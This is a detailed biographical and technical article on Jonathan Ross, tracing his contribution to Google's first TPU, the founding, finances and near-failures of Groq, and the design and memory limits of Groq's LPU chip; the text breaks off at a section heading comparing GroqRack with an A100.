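# Jonathan Ross: from Google's TPU project to founding Groq

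## How did Ross come to Google, and what was his part in the first TPU?

Jonathan Ross is an engineer who worked on Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, and founded the AI chip company Groq in 2016. In December 2025 Nvidia, whose chips do most of the world's AI computing, made a deal with Groq worth about $20 billion, and Ross moved to Nvidia. His reputation began with the TPU, but published accounts differ widely on how much of the chip was his work.

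### Education and a first job with chips

Ross has no degree. Goldman (2024) reports in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips* that he left high school because he was bored, then learned to program, spent some time at Hunter College and got into New York University (NYU). He took doctoral classes there as an undergraduate for two years before dropping out again, and then got a job at Google. *Jonathan Ross*, a biography published by his own company, Groq, adds that he was the first computer science undergraduate at NYU to complete courses restricted to PhD students.

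In the Modern CTO podcast episode *Jonathan Ross*, Ross recalls applying for a job at a small finance firm as an undergraduate. The firm's chief technology officer asked how to cut the delay in its systems. Ross suggested a chip, probably a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. He knew the terms from an online video game about chip design. The officer hired him on the spot and gave him an FPGA to program. Ross had never taken a hardware course, so he treated the job like writing software.

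Ross is the only source for this story, but it would explain how someone in Google's advertising business acquired the skill that his account of the TPU depends on.

### Two accounts of how the TPU began

A neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. Each artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A layer is a set of neurons whose outputs become the next layer's inputs. Training sets the weights from data, and inference runs the finished network to get answers. Inference happens every time somebody uses a product built on the network, so the computation it requires grows with the number of users.

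In a 2026 interview that Zhang (张) published in Chinese in *Groq CEO谈“芯片架构”*, Ross recalls a lunch in New York with Google's speech recognition team. The team had trained a model that transcribed speech better than people do, but Google lacked the computing power to offer it widely, so it restricted the model to Nexus phones, an old line of Android handsets. Ross took up the problem as a 20% project, Google's name for work that engineers could choose alongside their assigned job. He moved the team's model onto an FPGA and designed a general architecture for it.

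Then Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, looked at how much money and computing the company was about to commit and concluded that it might as well make an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip built for one kind of task. Ross recalls wondering how hard that could be, and it turned out to be very hard.

Chamath Palihapitiya, an early investor in Groq, tells much the same story on the website of his firm, Social Capital. In his version, Ross worked on ad optimisation by day, overheard the speech team complaining, asked for some budget and joined the accelerator work at night. Palihapitiya was introducing a conversation with Ross and presumably heard the story from him, so the two versions count as a single source.

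Google had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006, according to its engineers' paper *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The options were FPGAs, ASICs and graphics processing units (GPUs), the highly parallel chips that Nvidia sells. For years Google decided against them, because the few applications that would benefit could run almost free on spare capacity. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that its data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks did the speech recognition. The company started a high-priority project to make an ASIC for inference, with a target of ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The team went from design to deployment in 15 months.

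In slides for a 2025 talk, Jouppi dates the start of the project to late 2013. Jouppi also joined Google then, according to a Wired article that pbokelly (2017) quotes in *Google's TPU Chip Helped It Avoid Building Dozens of New Data Centers*. Fifteen months later is early 2015, when the first TPUs went into service, so the dates are consistent.

In *TPU transformation*, Google's own ten-year history of the chip, Gartenberg (2024) quotes Dean describing the three-minute calculation as "back-of-the-napkin math". Gartenberg also quotes Jouppi and the hardware engineer Andy Swing, but does not name Ross.

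These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, since both start from speech recognition that Google could not afford to run at scale, and in both Dean does a decisive calculation. Jouppi and colleagues give firmer support for Ross in their discussion of related work, where they write that "the TPU project actually began with FPGAs" and that the team dropped them because GPUs of the time performed better. Jouppi explained in The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s TPU Architecture* that an FPGA is easy to change, but that this flexibility makes it much slower and much less energy-efficient than an ASIC.

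An FPGA reached Google's data centres six months before the ASIC. The TPU team later called it a "pipe cleaner" for the steps needed to put a new accelerator into service, in a retrospective quoted in The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit*. None of these Google accounts names the person who built it. The order of events is also unclear, because Ross puts his FPGA work before Dean's analysis, while Jouppi and colleagues put the projection before the project.

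### How the first TPU multiplies matrices

The schedule shaped the design of the TPU, a card that plugs into an existing server and takes its instructions from that server, so the team didn't have to build control circuits to fetch them. According to a Google Cloud explainer, the card fits a slot meant for a hard disk, runs at 700 MHz and draws 40 watts.

Most of the work in a neural network layer is multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of inputs. For 256 inputs, output number $j$ is

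$$y_j = w_{1,j}\,x_1 + w_{2,j}\,x_2 + \dots + w_{256,j}\,x_{256}.$$

The TPU does this with a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each of which can multiply two 8-bit whole numbers and add the product to a running sum.

1. A block of weights moves into the grid from the top until every cell holds one weight.
2. The inputs enter from the left edge. At each tick of the clock they move one cell to the right. Each row starts one tick behind the row above it, so the calculation crosses the grid as a diagonal wave.
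3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below.
4. A sum that reaches the bottom of a column has collected 256 products. It goes into a store of accumulators, and a separate unit then applies the neuron's function.

The results return to a 24 MiB buffer on the chip, ready to be used as inputs to the next layer. The chip processes larger matrices in blocks, so a 600 × 600 matrix needs nine blocks, in a three-by-three grid.

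Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array, by analogy with the regular pumping of the heart. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described it in 1978. It mainly saves energy, because reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes far more power than doing arithmetic on it, and here one read of an input supplies a whole row of 256 multiplications.

The peak rate follows directly. With every cell doing one multiplication and one addition per tick, the chip performs

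$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 700{,}000{,}000 \approx 92 \text{ trillion operations per second.}$$

Most of Google's networks fell far short of that figure because the weights are stored in separate memory chips, which hold 8 GiB but deliver only 34 billion bytes a second. At one byte per weight, the chip must use each weight about 1,350 times per fetch to keep the grid busy. The usual way to reuse a weight is to process many requests in a batch, but collecting a large batch keeps users waiting.

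One of Google's networks ran in batches of 200, so the chip used each weight in 200 multiply-and-add steps per fetch. Memory could supply 34 billion weights a second, and each step counts as two operations, so the limit was 200 × 34 billion × 2, or 13.6 trillion operations a second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion.

### The TPU against the chips of 2015

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google used in the same data centres, an Intel Haswell server processor (CPU) and an Nvidia K80 GPU. They ran six networks from live Google products, which represented 95% of the TPU's workload. Two were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Two were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry information along a sequence such as a sentence. Two were convolutional networks (CNNs), where each neuron takes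 in only neighbouring inputs, such as a patch of an image.

| Network | Multiply-adds per byte of weights | Trillion operations per second on the TPU | TPU speed relative to Haswell | TPU speed relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 200 | 12.3 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| MLP1 | 168 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| LSTM0 | 64 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| LSTM1 | 96 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| CNN0 | 2,888 | 86.0 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
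| CNN1 | 1,750 | 14.1 | 71.0 | 26.3 |

*Results from Jouppi and colleagues. Relative speeds are per chip and include time spent on the host server; a K80 card carries two chips.*

The main result is that the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary CPUs and GPUs. Weighted by how much Google used each network, it was 29 times as fast as the Haswell CPU and 15 times as fast as the K80 GPU. The speedup varied widely between networks, and on one of the LSTMs the TPU only tied with the GPU.

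Memory bandwidth limited four of the six neural networks, the MLPs and the LSTMs, which made up about 90% of the workload. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with the K80's faster memory and found that it would run roughly three times as fast. They say they might have designed this chip if they had had more than 15 months.

Part of the TPU's lead came from users' need for fast answers. The developers of MLP0 required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Around that limit, the TPU handled 225,000 requests a second, the K80 GPU about 13,500 and Haswell about 5,500. The GPU could handle many more requests a second with larger batches, but then its answers exceeded the time limit.

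The comparison was already becoming outdated when it appeared. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) pointed out that newer chips had surpassed the ones Google tested. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's later P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but say it wasn't available in early 2015. They also ran the CPU on slower floating-point arithmetic, and in the one case where they tried 8-bit arithmetic, it sped up about 3.5 times. A similar gain in every test would have cut the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, still a large lead for a first chip. Demand inside Google bore this out. Swing told Gartenberg that the team had expected to build fewer than 10,000 TPUs and ended up building more than 100,000.

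### How much of it was Ross's work?

Ross's own account of his role is among the more modest. On the Modern CTO podcast, he said that he "helped design" the TPU and implemented a lot of it. According to Groq's biography of him, he began the TPU effort as a 20% project and "designed and implemented the core elements of the original chip". The World Economic Forum's profile, *Jonathan Ross*, has almost the same wording, so it hardly counts as separate confirmation. According to Masters of Scale's *Jonathan Ross*, he led the TPU's development. The introduction to Senra's interview *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026) calls him the TPU's inventor.

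"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" contradicts the claim that Ross led the project. It names Jouppi as "the senior architect of the whole project" and thanks Luiz Barroso and James Laudon for helping to start it. Ross is one of 76 authors, and his place in the list doesn't show how much he contributed, because everyone after the first four appears in alphabetical order.

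The best evidence for Ross is in the paper's bibliography. Short of space, Jouppi and colleagues refer readers to six patent applications from 2015 for further detail on the chip. Ross is the first or only inventor on four of them:

- *Neural network processor* covers the overall design. Ross, Jouppi and colleagues (2017) claim a two-dimensional systolic array, a unit that applies the neurons' function to its sums, a buffer that feeds the results back in, and a sequencer that takes instructions from a host. The other inventors are Norman Jouppi, Andrew Phelps, Clifford Young, Thomas Norrie, Gregory Thorson and Dan Luu.
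- *Computing convolutions using a neural network processor*, by Ross and Phelps (2017), covers the running of convolutional layers on such a chip.
- *Prefetching weights for use in a neural network processor* lists Ross (2016) alone. It covers a systolic array with a unit that fetches weights. The TPU keeps a second block of weights ready in the grid, which hides the 256 ticks it takes to move a block in.
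- *Rotating data for neural network computations*, by Ross and Thorson (2017), concerns how the chip arranges the inputs to a convolutional layer.

The two applications without Ross deal with the vector unit and with batch processing.

Patents are stronger evidence of Ross's role than biographies, because US law requires every named inventor to have contributed to the idea behind at least one claim, and naming the wrong people can put the patent at risk. Ross is named first on the central patent, but the order of names has no legal force, so this does not make him its chief inventor. Still, that patent lists the main parts of the TPU, and he is the sole inventor on weight prefetching, which bears directly on the chip's worst bottleneck.

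The record supports the claim that Ross designed core elements of the first TPU, though not alone. It does not support calling him the TPU's inventor, because he shares the patent on the overall design with six other people, and the systolic array at its centre dates from the 1970s. Goldman's statement that he "helped invent" the chip is accurate.

It is harder to tell whether Ross started the project. The patents are little help because Google filed the provisional applications for at least two of them, covering the overall design and the prefetching, on 21 May 2015, when TPUs were already in service. The European Patent Office's *Prefetching weights for use in a neural network processor* (2021) records that date for the prefetching patent. Jouppi and colleagues confirm that the project began with FPGAs but don't say who began it. They thank Barroso and Laudon for "helping" start the project,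 so someone else may also have been involved. The Chip Letter, which has no stake in Groq, lists Ross as a member of the original team. He probably did begin an FPGA effort that contributed to the TPU, but the stronger claim, that the TPU exists because of his 20% project, is supported only by Ross and people with a stake in his company.

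## Why did Ross leave Google, and how did Groq survive and raise money?

After the TPU, Ross joined the Rapid Eval Team at Google X, the division that works on the company's long shots. The introduction to an EE Times Weekend interview that Groq reposted calls this team the first stage of Google X's "Moonshots factory". Ross's job was to think up and start new businesses for Google's parent company, Alphabet. On The Eric Ries Show, he described his colleagues as the people with "all the crazy ideas". Neither account identifies any of his ideas. He probably spent less than two years at Google X, because TPUs went into service in early 2015 and he left Google in September 2016.

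Ross has given more than one reason for leaving Google. He told Ries that starting a company seemed less risky than staying and watching his project die. He puts the most emphasis on what happened when DeepMind, Google's AI lab, moved its Go-playing program AlphaGo onto TPUs.

### Did faster chips make AlphaGo stronger?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. According to HackerNoon's *What is the Language Processing Unit (LPU)?*, AlphaGo lost a test game about a month before the match but won by a wide margin after DeepMind moved it to TPUs, which convinced Ross that computing power was holding AI back.

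Ross has since given figures for AlphaGo's improvement. A summary published with *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* gives its Elo rating as 3,200 on GPUs and 3,900 on "LPUs". The LPU is Groq's chip and did not exist in 2016, so this must mean TPUs. *Jonathan Ross on Groq* (Podcast Alpha, 2026) summarises the same interview but gives a gain of "300+" points for the same model.

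Elo ratings predict who will win. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 300 points means winning about 85% of games, and a lead of 700 means winning about 98%, so the two summaries describe quite different improvements.

DeepMind published ratings for each version of the program in 2017. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move.

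| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, October 2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, March 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60 online games against professionals, January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (learned without human games) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

*Tournament results from Silver and colleagues.*

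Ross's figures are close to the ratings of the first two programs, which are 595 points apart. But that gap reflects five months of other improvements as well as the change in hardware. AlphaGo Lee's neural networks were larger than AlphaGo Fan's and trained for longer, and its network for estimating who is winning learned from stronger games. Testing Ross's claim would require running the same networks on both kinds of chip, and the published ratings don't include such a test. If Podcast Alpha's figure of 300 points is right, the TPUs account for about half the gap.

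The general idea behind the claim is sound. AlphaGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and using its networks to judge the resulting positions, so a faster chip lets it examine more positions in the same time. Computation during play clearly made a large difference, since Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 when its network played without this search.

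Hardware was still only one reason AlphaGo improved. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were more than 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's growing efficiency to hardware gains at first and "more recently algorithmic advances". Ross had seen a real improvement, but his numbers overstate how much of it came from the chip. He also gave them after years of selling fast inference chips, so they are weak evidence of what he was thinking in 2016.

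### Two founders and a secretive start-up

Groq received its first funding within months of Ross's departure. SiliconANGLE's *Stealth AI chip maker founded by ex-Google engineers raises $10.3M* (2017) relays a report by CNBC, which found the funding in US Securities and Exchange Commission filings from October and December 2016. The news came out in April 2017, so some accounts date the investment to that year. The money came from Palihapitiya of Social Capital. PE Insights reports that he first heard of Google's chip on an earnings call.

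Palihapitiya told CNBC that Groq had eight of the ten people who originally built the TPU, according to BigDATAwire's *New AI Chips to Give GPUs a Run for Deep Learning Money* (2017). He was promoting his own investment, and Ross is the only one of the eight named in the reports that repeat the figure. The TPU paper has 76 authors, so he must have been counting a much smaller group from the start of the project. Groq may well have hired most of that group, but there is no list of its members to check.

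The filings listed two principals, Ross and Douglas Wightman. Wightman had worked at Google X and was not an author of the TPU paper. Later profiles often call Ross Groq's founder and omit Wightman, although Wightman was its first chief executive. Electronic Design's *Groq, Secretive Start-Up Rooted in Google, Hires Top Xilinx Executive* still identified him as chief executive in a correction dated 28 August 2017. At that point Groq had no website and had just hired Krishna Rangasayee, formerly head of global sales at the FPGA maker Xilinx, as chief operating officer.

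Ross probably took over as chief executive between then and the end of 2018. The exact date isn't public, but he told EE Times Weekend that he lacked confidence when he first became a CEO and was struggling as a leader about two years into Groq, which would be 2018. Wightman stayed at Groq even after Ross moved to Nvidia, according to eWeek's *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal*.

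### Bad management and three weeks of cash

Ross told Senra in *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* that he was a terrible leader when he started, and that learning to manage people probably set Groq back three to four years. He prefers to set a direction and leave people to it, but he had hired people who were used to instructions, and work stopped because they didn't know what to do. Eventually he would get frustrated and give orders, which came so unnaturally to him that people didn't accept them.

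What helped, he told EE Times Weekend, was a day spent shadowing the chief executive of a well-known company with about 2,000 people. In each meeting, the executive's response was the one Ross had been thinking of. He left with a confidence he had never had before. He later hired people who could work on their own and gave everyone at Groq a coin stamped with a single goal, 25 million tokens per second. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

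Other mistakes came from deferring to his staff. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarised the Senra interview, the head of the software platform GitHub once asked whether Groq's chips could run a language model that completes code. Ross's team told him it wouldn't work, so he didn't pursue it. He gave up a second opportunity in the same way. The third time, he did the arithmetic himself and concluded that the chips could do it. His staff disagreed, but Groq eventually reached the performance he had calculated.

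It is hard to say whether all this delayed Groq by three to four years. Groq took considerably longer to bring a chip to market than the 15 months Google's team had needed for the TPU, but Google's engineers had a rich employer and an in-house customer. Better management also would not have solved Groq's lack of a large market, and if the company had finished a chip three years sooner, it would have waited even longer for one. Forbes reported in a 2024 video that demand for very fast inference was limited until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Ross conceded there that he had started Groq "maybe a little bit early".

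Ross recalls, in a quotation collected by CEOInterviews.AI, that Groq was once about three weeks from running out of money. The AI Corner adds that managers had already drawn up a layoff list. Groq was still building its compiler, the software that turns a neural network into instructions for the chip, and Ross thought cutting the team would kill the company.

Instead, he called an all-staff meeting, put up pictures in the style of Second World War posters for war bonds, and offered "Groq bonds", which were really shares in the company that employees could take in exchange for salary. Ross says that 80% of them took part and that about half went down to the legal minimum salary, in some cases from six figures to $50,000. Fewer than 10% of staff left after the announcement, a lower rate than before the crisis. The savings made Groq's money last two more months.

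The accounts disagree about when this happened. Podcast Alpha places the pay cuts two years before the Nvidia deal, which would be late 2023. Forbes reports that Groq was a month from running out of money in 2019. That date fits the details much better, because Groq had no product yet, and by 2021 it was shipping chips. The $50,000 salary also fits 2019, because California requires employers to pay most salaried professionals at least twice the full-time minimum wage. That came to $49,920 in 2019 for companies with more than 25 employees, but $64,480 in 2023. The Groq bonds therefore almost certainly date from around 2019, although Ross also told Forbes that Groq "nearly died many times", so it may have been short of cash again later.

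Ross credits the scheme with saving the company. It clearly kept the team together, but two months of extra cash could not have carried Groq to its next large funding round in 2021, so other money must have come in. Groq had raised $67 million before that round, about $62 million of it from two known investments, so equity included in that total can explain at most about $5 million of the other money. The rest may have been loans, payments from customers or something else that Groq never announced.

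### Who paid for Groq

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | $10.3 million | Social Capital | Not public |
| September 2018 | $52 million | Social Capital | Not public |
| April 2021 | $300 million | Tiger Global and D1 Capital | $1.1 billion |
| August 2024 | $640 million | BlackRock | $2.8 billion |
| September 2025 | $750 million | Disruptive | $6.9 billion |

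*Groq's main funding rounds before the Nvidia deal, about $1.75 billion in all.*

Social Capital led the 2018 round as well as the first one, according to StartupIntros' *Series B funding round for Groq raising $52M in September 2018*. Ross told Senra that Groq depended so heavily on one backer because West Coast venture capitalists behave like lemmings, and once one firm turns a start-up down, the others follow. He said a few of Groq's early investors had lost standing, and other firms stayed away from Groq because of its association with them. Investors also had reason to hesitate because Groq had no product and was taking on Nvidia.

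The 2021 round fits Ross's account of which investors eventually agreed to fund Groq. Two of its investors, Tiger Global and D1, are New York funds that buy shares in private and listed companies. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which advised D1, also lists The Spruce House Partnership and Addition among the investors. Electronic Design reported that Groq had by then begun shipping its first chip in accelerator cards and complete systems, and that it wanted the money partly to increase production and hire engineers.

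Three years later Groq needed cash again. That March, the company told Axios that it had just raised a small amount and was preparing a larger round (*AI chip startup Groq grabs the spotlight*, 2024). Mascarenhas and Palazzolo reported in *Groq, an Nvidia Rival, Nears $2.2 Billion-Valuation BlackRock Deal* that Groq expected to complete a BlackRock-led round of more than $300 million within two weeks. The final round was about twice as large, at a higher valuation, and its investors included investment arms of Cisco and Samsung.

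The investors were betting almost entirely on Groq's future. Forbes saw financial documents showing 2023 sales as low as $3.4 million and a net loss of $88.3 million. On those figures, the $2.8 billion valuation was more than 800 times the previous year's sales. A change in February 2024 had made that price seem reasonable.

### From selling chips to selling answers

Until then Groq's main business was hardware, which was slow to sell because customers had to buy unfamiliar machines before finding out how well their models would run on them. Goldman reports that Groq struggled to show people what its chips could do until it built its own chatbot. The chatbot ran other companies' open models, including Meta's Llama, and anyone could try it on Groq's website.

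A developer then posted a short video of it on X, showing a model from the French company Mistral producing answers hundreds of words long in less than a second. The next day, Ross was in Oslo trying to interest Norwegian politicians and executives in a European data centre. His demonstration began to lag because the video had sent more people to the site than Groq's servers could handle.

Groq moved quickly to turn the attention into a business. On 19 February 2024 it opened GroqCloud, a service that lets developers use its chips over the internet. It then bought the start-up Definitive Intelligence and put its head, Sunny Madra, in charge of GroqCloud, according to insideHPC's *Groq Acquires Definitive Intelligence to Launch GroqCloud* (2024). Developers could sign up, copy sample code and start sending requests without buying a chip or talking to a salesperson.

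Six months later 300,000 developers were using the service, but nearly all of them paid nothing. Ross told Goldman that Groq had opened paid access to just over 30 customers because it didn't have enough capacity. He planned to spend the new funding on more hardware and recover "every dollar" of it from customers. In September 2025 Groq (2025) reported more than two million developers. That figure doesn't separate free users from paying ones, so it is a better measure of sign-ups than of income.

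The switch meant that Groq needed far more capital to grow. A company that sells chips is paid on delivery, but one that rents them out must first pay to make them, house them in a data centre and power them, and then earn the cost back over months or years. Groq's revenue now also depended on how quickly it could find space and power.

### The Saudi commitment and the missed forecast

In February 2025 Groq announced a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia to pay for more of Groq's inference hardware in the kingdom, around a data centre in Dammam. Saudi Arabia did not get shares in return, and the money was expected business rather than capital. Adding it to the investments in the table would nearly double Groq's apparent funding.

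Some of the hardware arrived. Masters of Scale's *Groq founder Jonathan Ross* credits Ross with deploying about 20,000 chips in 51 days. There appears to be no public figure for how much of the $1.5 billion Saudi Arabia spent. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the chip industry, reported that delays to the contract had hurt Groq's forecasts and that Saudi purchases of Nvidia and AMD chips were adding to the competition.

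Around the time of the Saudi announcement, Groq told investors to expect more than $2 billion in revenue for 2025. Within a few months it cut that forecast to just over $500 million, according to Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round*. A Groq spokesperson told The Information that the company had moved some of the revenue to 2026 because it lacked data centre capacity. This explanation is consistent with the Saudi delays and with Groq's business, which can't earn anything from a chip until there is a data centre to run it in.

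Sacra's *Groq* estimates the company's 2024 revenue at $90 million, so even the lower forecast of $500 million required revenue to grow more than fivefold. That matches what Groq was telling investors in mid-2025, when The Information reported on talks at a $6 billion valuation. Sacra puts 2025 cloud revenue at a little over $40 million, against expenses of more than $64 million. If that is right, GroqCloud was losing money and supplied less than a tenth of the forecast revenue, and most of the rest had to come from large infrastructure contracts like the Saudi one.

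Even after cutting its 2025 revenue forecast by three quarters, Groq raised more in its September 2025 round than it had first sought, at well over twice its 2024 valuation. Groq has not published accounts for 2025. Some reference pages list revenue of $500 million for that year, but that figure matches the reduced forecast, so it is probably not a measured result.

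## How does Groq's chip work, and what do measurements show?

GroqCloud's main attraction was its speed, most of which comes from where Groq's chip stores a model's weights. Groq first called the chip the Tensor Streaming Processor (TSP) and later renamed it the Language Processing Unit (LPU).

### Why writing text takes so long

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each new token requires a pass through nearly all the weights. With a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token.

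Take Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on Nvidia's A100, a GPU released in 2020. The model's 6.7 billion weights occupy 13.5 GB at two bytes each. The A100's memory delivers 1.6 TB a second, and its arithmetic units can do 312 trillion operations a second. The minimum times per token are therefore

$$\text{reading: } \frac{13.5\ \text{GB}}{1{,}600\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 8.4\ \text{ms}, \qquad \text{arithmetic: } \frac{2 \times 6.7\ \text{billion}}{312\ \text{trillion/s}} \approx 0.04\ \text{ms}.$$

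*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) reports measured times of 11.9 to 13.6 ms per token on this GPU, so reading weights probably takes most of the time.

Batching requests, as Google did on the TPU, makes tokens cheaper but doesn't get any single user an answer sooner. It also doesn't reduce how much each conversation must read from the key-value (KV) cache, the numbers that the model stores for every earlier token and rereads at each step. Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that each conversation has its own cache, so attention, the part of the model that uses it, stays limited by memory at any batch size.

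### How data moves through the chip

Groq's solution was to keep the weights in SRAM, fast memory on the chip itself. The first-generation chip, made on a 14 nm process, runs at 900 MHz and has 220 MiB (about 230 MB) of SRAM. Groq specifies a memory bandwidth of 80 TB/s. Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020) calculate a lower figure in *Think Fast*, 55 TiB/s at 1 GHz. Both figures are more than 30 times the bandwidth of the A100's main memory.

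Groq's chip groups its parts by function into vertical strips called slices. Units for simple arithmetic sit in the middle of the chip, with 44 memory slices on each side and the matrix units towards the outer edges. An ordinary multi-core processor instead has many copies of the same core, each with its own arithmetic and control circuits.

Data crosses the chip horizontally on 64 streams, half in each direction, and moves one step per clock tick. Instructions travel up the slices and meet the data on the way. Adding two lists of numbers, X and Y, takes four instructions:

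1. One memory slice reads X onto a stream.
2. Another reads Y onto a second stream. If Y has one step further to travel, this read happens one tick earlier.
3. The arithmetic unit adds the numbers as they pass and puts the sums on a stream.
4. A memory slice takes the sums off the stream and stores them.

Results can also flow straight into another unit without going back to memory, much like parts on an assembly line.

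All this depends on exact timing. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TauLang*, a paper on programming such chips, write the condition as

$$t_P + d_P + 1 + \delta = t_C + s_C.$$

Groq's compiler schedules every operation before the program runs, which is called static scheduling. It has to make each value arrive at the tick when the instruction that uses it picks up its inputs. The instruction that produces the value starts at tick $t_P$ and takes $d_P$ ticks to put it on a stream. The value then travels $\delta$ steps, at one step per tick. The instruction that uses the value starts at $t_C$ and picks up its inputs $s_C$ ticks later, so the schedule must satisfy $t_P + d_P + \delta = t_C + s_C$.

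The chip therefore has no caches, which keep copies of recently used data, and no branch prediction, which guesses what a program will do next. Both make ordinary processors faster on average but harder to predict. Abts and colleagues say instruction control takes up less than 3% of the LPU's area. The chip has four multiplication grids of 320 × 320 cells and can fill all of them with new weights in under 40 ticks. The first TPU needed 256 ticks to fill one smaller grid.

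The drawback is that the software has to be exactly right. If a value arrives one tick late, the hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Good schedules are also hard to find. According to Yang and colleagues, Groq first ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 100 tokens a second, and its engineers then spent three months tuning the schedule to reach 300 on the same hardware.

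Ross told Turc (2026), in *An endless demand for compute*, that a fixed schedule can also handle mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. He compared the schedule to a calendar in which the time of a meeting is fixed but the person he meets can change. The chip fetches whichever expert the token needs, and the step takes the same time for any expert.

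### One schedule for thousands of chips

A large model needs many LPUs, so Groq extended the schedule to the connections between them. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022), which Ross again co-authored, describes a rack of 72 chips and a design that scales to 10,440 chips. Every chip also acts as a network switch.

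Groq's compiler gives every transfer between chips its own link and time slot, so the sending chip transmits the data without a request. In an ordinary network, a processor requests data and waits for a reply, and messages can queue at a busy link.

The schedule works only if the chips stay synchronized, but each has its own clock. Neighbouring chips exchange counter values every 256 ticks and correct the difference, and programs include short pauses that absorb any remaining drift. Resending a damaged message would disrupt the schedule, so messages carry extra bits that let the receiver repair small errors. After a larger error, the system runs the whole inference again.

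Groq tested its chips' timing by running BERT-Large, an older language model from Google, 24,240 times on four chips. Of these runs, 99% finished within 1,225 microseconds and all finished within 1,300. Most came within 2% of the compiler's prediction, and the remaining variation came from moving data to and from the host computer. These are the company's own measurements, but Usami and colleagues also found very steady timing on Groq hardware.

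### What the LPU has in common with the TPU

The first TPU already had predictable timing. Jouppi and colleagues argue that predictable timing suits strict response-time limits better than the features that improve the average speed of CPUs and GPUs. Software managed the TPU's on-chip buffer, as it manages the LPU's memory. The main change is that the first LPU has no external memory, where the TPU kept its weights.

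The LPU may have been Ross's answer to the TPU's memory bottleneck, but this is an inference, and neither Groq paper says so. When Turc asked what he had seen at Google that made him want to build something different, Ross said there wasn't enough computing power. There is firmer evidence that someone besides Ross contributed to both chips, since the 2020 paper thanks Greg Thorson, his co-inventor on two of the TPU patents, for early contributions.

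### How many chips does a large model need?

SRAM is fast but takes up a lot of space on a chip, so each LPU holds little. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 GB at one byte per weight:

$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{0.23\ \text{GB per chip}} \approx 304.3,$$

or at least 305 chips for the weights alone. The system on which Groq reached 300 tokens a second per user reportedly had about 576 chips, with 132 GB of memory between them. At two bytes per weight the model would need 140 GB and wouldn't fit, so Groq must have stored at least some of the weights more compactly.

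With one-byte weights, about 62 GB is left over. The program's instructions take some of that, as do intermediate results and data passing between chips. The KV cache takes much of the rest. For one conversation at two bytes per number, its size in bytes is

$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times n \times 2,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key-value heads (sets of stored keys and values) per layer, $d$ the size of each head and $n$ the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 GB for Llama 2 70B at about 4,000 tokens. The spare 62 GB could hold at most 46 such conversations, even if nothing else used it. At 128,000 tokens, more than this model supports, a single conversation would need 43 GB.

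At one byte per weight, a trillion-parameter model would need about 4,350 first-generation chips, or roughly 60 racks. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size would need just as many, because all its experts have to stay in memory even though each token uses only a few.

By comparison, a single Nvidia B200 has 192 GB of memory (Sharma, 2025, *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference*), enough to hold the 70-billion-parameter model with room to spare. But its memory delivers 8 TB/s, so it can read 70 GB only about 114 times a second. To give one user 300 tokens a second, an operator would have to split the reading between several GPUs or get more than one token from each pass.

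### GroqRack against an A100

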